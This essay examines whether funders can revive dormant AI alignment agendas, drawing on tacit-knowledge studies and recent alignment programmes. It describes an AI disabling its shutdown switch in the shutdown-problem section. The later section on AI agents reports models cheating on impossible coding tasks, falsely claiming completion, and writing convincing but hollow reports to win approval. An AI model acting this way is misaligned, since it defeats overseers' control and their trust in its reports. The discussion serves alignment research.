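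Collins chose the laser partly because it made the transfer of knowledge easy to study. Success was easy to define, because a laser either works or doesn't. Only a few laboratories were building one, so he could interview people at all of them, and their contacts with each other were recent enough to remember. Differences between the finished lasers helped him trace who had learned what from whom.

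He found that no laboratory got its laser working from written information alone, even when the instructions were detailed. The successful builders had all spent time with people from a laboratory that already had a working laser. Talking to a go-between who knew a lot about the laser but had never built one was not enough, and some people failed even after contact with a successful builder.

Part of the trouble was that the builders didn't know everything they were doing right. For example, the wire between the electrical store and one of the electrodes had to be short, and some people had kept it short only because they had copied the layout of a laser they had seen. They could not have put this in their instructions, but a visitor could copy the layout without either side understanding why it mattered.

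This counts against a funder's hope of restarting an agenda through fluent outsiders, because they would be the same kind of go-between. But the study covers only a few laboratories, and some of them were rivals. Scientists admitted to answering each other's questions truthfully while leaving things out. Secrecy therefore caused some of the failures, and it should be less of a problem in a dormant agenda, where former researchers have little left to protect.

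Collins later studied a case that took much longer. Physicists in Moscow had measured how well a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating, and for about twenty years nobody in the West could repeat their results. The Russians hung the crystal from a silk thread greased with pig fat, using a technique too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group succeeded after its members visited Moscow and one of the Russians visited Glasgow. Collins suggested that experimenters should report how difficult it was to get a measurement working. Alignment researchers could easily do the same. If a paper reported that an experiment failed for five months before it worked, a successor would know not to give up after two months.

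### Rebuilding Joule's experiment

In the laser and sapphire cases, somebody could still do the work. The historian Otto Sibum's problem was closer to reviving a fully dormant agenda, because he wanted to repeat experiments whose practitioners had died long ago. He worked with the physics department's workshop at the University of Oldenburg to build copies of old instruments, then tried to perform the experiments with them.

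One was James Joule's measurement of how much mechanical work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. Falling weights turned a paddle in a container of water, and the friction warmed the water. In the version Joule published in 1850, weights of about 26 kilograms fell 1.6 metres a total of 20 times, and an assistant wound them back up between falls. This raised the temperature by only about 0.3°C, so an error of 0.03°C would change the answer by about 10 per cent.

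In the 2013 interview *Science is better understood through the engagement with its objects* (UABDivulga), Sibum says that a first attempt with a replica usually ends in a mess. He then rereads the original publication and finds that the author left out an important hint or that the drawing was wrong. A page on related research at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science treats such breakdowns as the way experimenters acquire the physical skill. With Joule's apparatus, Sibum found that he needed extraordinary skill at measuring temperature. He also needed a second person, not mentioned in Joule's publication, who was strong enough to wind up the weights quickly. An untrained helper would sweat and give off enough heat to spoil the measurement.

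Sibum then asked where Joule could have learned to measure temperature so well. Joule was the son of a rich Manchester brewer and worked in the brewery. Brewers were the real experts in thermometry at the time. They were learning to make beer on a large scale, which required exact temperatures, and the government wanted precise measurements to tax the alcohol. Joule had also worked with an instrument maker, who built him an unusually sensitive thermometer.

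Sibum shows that people can recover a good deal of lost practice without a living teacher, but he had a doctorate in physics, professional craftsmen and plenty of time. Most importantly, physicists now know the right answer to Joule's question, so Sibum could tell when his replica wasn't working. Someone who revives an unsolved alignment problem has no such answer to compare with. Sibum also warns that his difficulties may not have been the same as Joule's, so he may have found a new way to do the experiment instead of recovering the old one, though a funder would probably be happy with either.

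His detective work is the part a fluent outsider could copy most easily. If nobody is left who knows how to set fair questions for a debate experiment, people outside the field may do something similar, such as examiners or the organisers of debating competitions. Looking for them requires curiosity and a good idea of what the missing skill is, but no practice in debate research.

The original teaching project also nearly disappeared. Sibum's former physics professor had championed the use of historical experiments at Oldenburg, but after he retired, the department took a different view of physics teaching. By 2013 little of it remained there, although people continued the work at other universities.

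### Lasers, code and proofs

Alignment researchers don't build lasers, so this may only partly apply to them. Collins thought it applied to theory as well, because even simple algebra depends on unwritten rules about what one can do with a symbol. For example, a student has to know that *x* means the same thing in chalk as in ink, but may mean something different in the next problem. Collins studied experimental physicists because it was easier to see what they were doing, and admitted that he didn't know how to observe the same process in theorists, so his claim about theory is an argument rather than an empirical finding.

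Repeating an old machine-learning experiment should be much easier than copying the laser, because a researcher can email the complete code, data and trained model. The recipient can then run the experiment without knowing what all of it does. Changes to the software it relies on may cause trouble, but a good programmer can usually fix this.

People who never practised an agenda may also find it hard to know what to do next, or what to distrust. Irving gives an example from a Google DeepMind project around 2022. His team had a model that was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. They then trained it to write poetry, and it wrote horribly racist poems on request. He says experiences like this are part of why he doubts that good behaviour will carry over to much more capable systems. Someone who has watched many models fail in such ways will probably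 be better at guessing where the next one will fail than someone who has only heard the story.

Proofs are even easier to copy, as the classification of finite simple groups showed. But a new team in agent foundations would soon run out of old proofs to check and have to propose its own definitions.

### Debate, the shutdown problem and assistance games

Three alignment agendas look at first like successful revivals. All three attracted new attention several years after researchers first proposed them, but people had continued to work on them in between:

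| Agenda | Original proposal | Some of the work in between | Later work | Original authors who took part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI debate | 2018, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei | Report on obfuscated arguments (2020), new theory (2023), experiments with language models (2024) | A new form of debate (2025) | Irving |
| The shutdown problem | 2015, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong | Papers on AI systems that people can safely interrupt or switch off (2016) | Elliott Thornley's theorems and training method (from 2023) | None as co-authors |
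| Assistance games | 2016, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan | Faster algorithm (2018), comparison with other ways of learning what people want (2020) | Large-scale test by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) | Russell and Dragan |

Debate continued largely because Irving kept working on it. He did so at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, and is now chief scientist at Resolution. In the 2025 version that he proposed with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras, one AI system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other gives a probability for each, so the second system no longer has to find the exact mistake in a long argument. The researchers proved that honesty can win under certain conditions, one of which is that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. This is progress, but Irving said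 in 2026 that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, a problem he had followed since Barnes found it.

The shutdown problem is the best example of newcomers taking up old work. Suppose an AI system gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off first, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect 5 points. If it can disable the switch by giving up 1 point, it can expect 9, so it does. One proposal in the 2015 paper was to give the system the missing 10 points whenever someone switches it off. It could then expect 10 points if it left the switch alone, so it would have no reason to resist. But it would also have no reason to keep the switch working, and would disable it if that saved any effort. MIRI's researchers did not find a way to meet all their requirements at once.

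Thornley, a philosopher, showed that the difficulty is quite general by proving that systems that satisfy a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, or to make them press it. He proposed training systems to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, but to prefer doing better within a run of any given length. In 2024 he and his co-authors tested this on simple AI systems that collected coins in a small grid world and could delay their own shutdown. The systems played the same grid repeatedly and earned less for repeating a run length. They learned to vary the length at random and to collect coins effectively whichever length they chose.

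Small grid worlds are far simpler than a capable AI system with plans of its own, so it is too early to call the problem solved. But Thornley added theorems and a testable method without having been at MIRI. Besides working from the 2015 paper, he discussed his ideas on the forums where alignment researchers argue. It probably helped that MIRI had stated the problem as a puzzle with explicit requirements, so a philosopher could use tools from decision theory without first learning everything that MIRI's researchers believed about AI.

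In an assistance game, a person and an AI system work towards a shared goal that only the person knows, so the system has to infer it from what the person does. If someone starts laying bricks in a square, the system may infer that they want a house and fetch more bricks, but it should hold off on the roof until it has evidence of what kind they want. Planning under this much uncertainty takes a lot of computing, so early work mostly stuck to very small problems. Laidlaw and colleagues built a version in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They combined the kind of search used to master Go with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and goals. In a test with people, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

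Better methods had made assistance games practical, and Russell and Dragan, who had helped propose them nine years earlier, were among the co-authors. This is good evidence that a neglected line of research can become more promising, but a funder can learn little from it about what would have happened if everyone who understood assistance games had left.

### Agent foundations at Resolution

The closest thing to a restart is the agent foundations team that Resolution set up in 2026, two years after MIRI parted with its own. Jeremy Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the new team will continue research in the spirit of the MIRI team. Its members are Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant worked on the subject at MIRI. The team plans to recruit experienced researchers first and junior ones later.

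The field had shrunk but not died out, so the group had little lost skill to recover. It also didn't need an outsider who could discuss the field fluently to choose its problems, and its first projects build on members' earlier work about concepts and trust. The group mostly lacked money and organisation, which a funder can provide.

Resolution's founders also thought that research with AI agents had become practical, because coding agents had improved rapidly since late 2025 and AI models had begun to make progress in research mathematics. Anyone following the news could have noticed both developments. Understanding why they mattered for alignment theory took some knowledge of the field, but probably not the ability to do the research. Gillen says it isn't clear how much AI will speed up the team's work, and he thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives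 soon.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. Someone who had never studied agent foundations could check both conditions, but neither measures the quality of the research.

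The grant covers a broad portfolio and largely delegates the choice of agendas to Resolution, where several research directors work under Irving with substantial freedom over their areas. It therefore doesn't show that Coefficient Giving has changed its mind about agent foundations since 2016. A grantmaker who delegates this way has to decide whether to trust Irving and his colleagues, which is easier than evaluating each of their theories. However, an agenda that Resolution's leaders dislike will need another funder.

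### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project tries to bring in people who have never worked on alignment. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (AI Security Institute, 2025) explains that solving the problem will need researchers from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before". The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how it narrowed them down.

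The Institute's staff first assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 applicants, about one in eight, who then worked with the Institute on their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board considered the full proposals. Sixty projects shared £27 million in funding, an average of about £450,000 each.

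The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. At half an hour each, 800 applications would take 400 hours to read, or a full working week for ten people. That much time may be enough to remove clearly weak proposals, but it gives little chance to a proposal that revives an unfamiliar theory and needs a lot of explanation.

The next stage is better suited to restarting old work. Each shortlisted applicant had four weeks with a research sponsor to develop the full application, and successful applicants can discuss their ideas with an experienced alignment researcher throughout the project. If Collins is right about the laser, this personal contact may be worth as much to a newcomer as the money. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are well-known economists who are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control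 of AI systems. They may still need someone to tell them which assumptions about AI are unrealistic.

Researchers also influenced which questions the fund asked. The Alignment Project says that some entries in its list of research areas are more detailed than others largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them, and that many of the alignment questions therefore concern debate and related methods. It tells readers that more detail doesn't mean more importance, and it accepts proposals on other problems. But applicants can respond more easily to a detailed question than to a general invitation. This gave debate, which people inside the fund understood, an advantage over a dormant agenda, which would have had nobody there to write its questions.

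Practitioners also have connections to the people they fund. One of the grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who is on the fund's advisory board. In a field this small, some of the people best qualified to advise will have good projects to propose. The separate reviewers and moderation board offer some protection against conflicts of interest. A generalist with no project of their own could add more by checking who had a say in each decision.

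The AI Security Institute originally expected to open another round of grants in summer 2026, but later announced in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Irving and other members of the alignment team that had run the fund left for Resolution in the same year. A researcher who used a first-round grant to return to an old problem may now need a different funder to continue, so an agenda restarted by one round of grants could stop again.

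### A $10,000 request

Mendel's $1 million grant is a good example of what an active grantmaker can do. It grew out of a request for $10,000 of computing time. According to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, the recipients, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without it. Their software-verification company, Theorem, later joined the start-up programme Y Combinator and raised money at one of the highest valuations in its group.

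The valuation is evidence that investors liked the company, not that the company has made AI safer. Still, Mendel seems to have made a large difference by talking to the right people at the right time.

However, Mendel was eliciting new work, not reviving old work. Gross was already running an experiment, knew how to do it and had asked for money, so Mendel didn't have to work out what researchers had forgotten or find somebody who remembered it. If nobody had been working on software verification, he would have had no funding request to enlarge.

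Some of the same methods could help restart a dormant agenda. For instance, Mendel could pitch it to promising researchers. He would need to know that it existed and be able to answer a sceptical mathematician's questions about why people had stopped working on it. The first conversation would probably go better if someone who used to work on the agenda joined.

Former researchers could also run part of the process. A commenter on Mendel's post had approached about ten people as possible grantmakers and found that many didn't want to leave research but would be interested in regranting, where a funder gives someone a budget to pass on to others. Resolution's grant includes a small budget for this. A funder could give $500,000 to someone who used to work on a dormant agenda and ask them to find two or three people worth supporting. The former researcher could judge the early work much better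 than the funder, though they might also be too generous to their old agenda.

### AI agents as the hands

A funder may eventually be able to restart an agenda by having AI agents do the work, without finding many researchers. A fluent outsider would direct the agents, much as the head of a large laboratory directs experiments he or she no longer performs. AI agents already do some alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that build tests for AI models, monitor models for bad behaviour and try to improve the scores of alignment methods.

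One of these scores comes from research on whether a weak AI model can usefully supervise a stronger one. Suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and the strong model gets 90 per cent if it learns from correct answers. If the strong model learns from the weak model's answers instead and gets 81 per cent, it has recovered 21 of the 30 points between them, for a score of 70 per cent. Human researchers devised this measure, and agents can now run experiments to raise the score without knowing why the measure is a good one, though somebody still needs to know that.

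AI agents would be very useful at the start of a revival. They could read every paper in the agenda, get the old code running, check the proofs and list the claims that depend on a missing step. A grantmaker could then ask a former researcher about the ten most puzzling items on the list, which would be a much better use of the researcher's time than a general interview.

Agents may be especially well suited to theory. Irving argues that AI models improve fastest at tasks with a clear test of success, and a proof provides one. Resolution is relying heavily on this. But its founders also write that models still lack the tacit knowledge of the best human researchers, including a sense of which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. They plan to have people with good research judgement direct the agents, whereas a fluent outsider would be directing them without that judgement.

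Bowkis and colleagues worry about what happens when people can't tell whether AI agents' research is right. They distinguish tasks with clear criteria, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" tasks, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system. People's judgement is unreliable on some fuzzy tasks, and agents that learn from it will repeat its mistakes even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. As agents take over more of the work, the human researchers would come to resemble "a funding body evaluating the outputs from a research grant", which is the position grantmakers are already in.

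Agents' mistakes may be harder to catch than people's. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as saving a test for hidden scheming under a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model they are testing. And they can produce far more research than anyone has time to read.

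In Irving's analogy, a Go program that trains only to beat one weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A director with a fluent but shallow grasp of an agenda could be like the weak opponent. Agents trained to win the director's approval might learn to write convincing reports without getting better at the research.

Current evidence gives this worry some support. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. The testers could easily spot this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but there may be nobody who knows whether a problem in a dormant agenda has a solution.

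Agreement between agents can also mislead a director. Suppose a director thinks an old approach has a 10 per cent chance of working, and that a favourable report is twice as likely if it works as if it doesn't. One favourable report would raise that chance to 18 per cent, and ten independent ones would raise it to 99 per cent. But if all ten rely on the same untested assumption about how AI models behave, together they may raise it little further than one would. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. A former practitioner is more likely than an outsider to recognise an assumption that the field has already tried and rejected.

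Funders can still try it. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with deciding whether a powerful AI system is safe to deploy, where one mistake could be catastrophic, but a failed attempt to revive an agenda would mostly waste money. A fluent director could reasonably use agents to find out whether an old approach deserves more attention, as long as someone with experience of the agenda checks the results before anyone relies on them. If nobody with that experience is left, the director should stick to results that a computer or an experiment can check.

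Even experienced researchers may disagree about whether the larger effort is succeeding. Yudkowsky and Irving debated before an audience in August 2026, and Irving signalled strong disagreement when Yudkowsky suggested that aligning superintelligent AI is beyond today's institutions (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

Funders could test fluent directors before depending on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a completed research project and comparing how well they and human researchers continue it. They also suggest having non-experts use agents to tackle problems that researchers have already solved, but too recently for the solutions to be in the agents' training data. A funder could combine these ideas by giving a grantmaker and an experienced researcher the same agents and the records from the first half of several finished alignment projects. Former project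 members could then mark the results without knowing who produced them. About half of the projects should have failed, so that the funder also learns whether the grantmaker knows when to stop.
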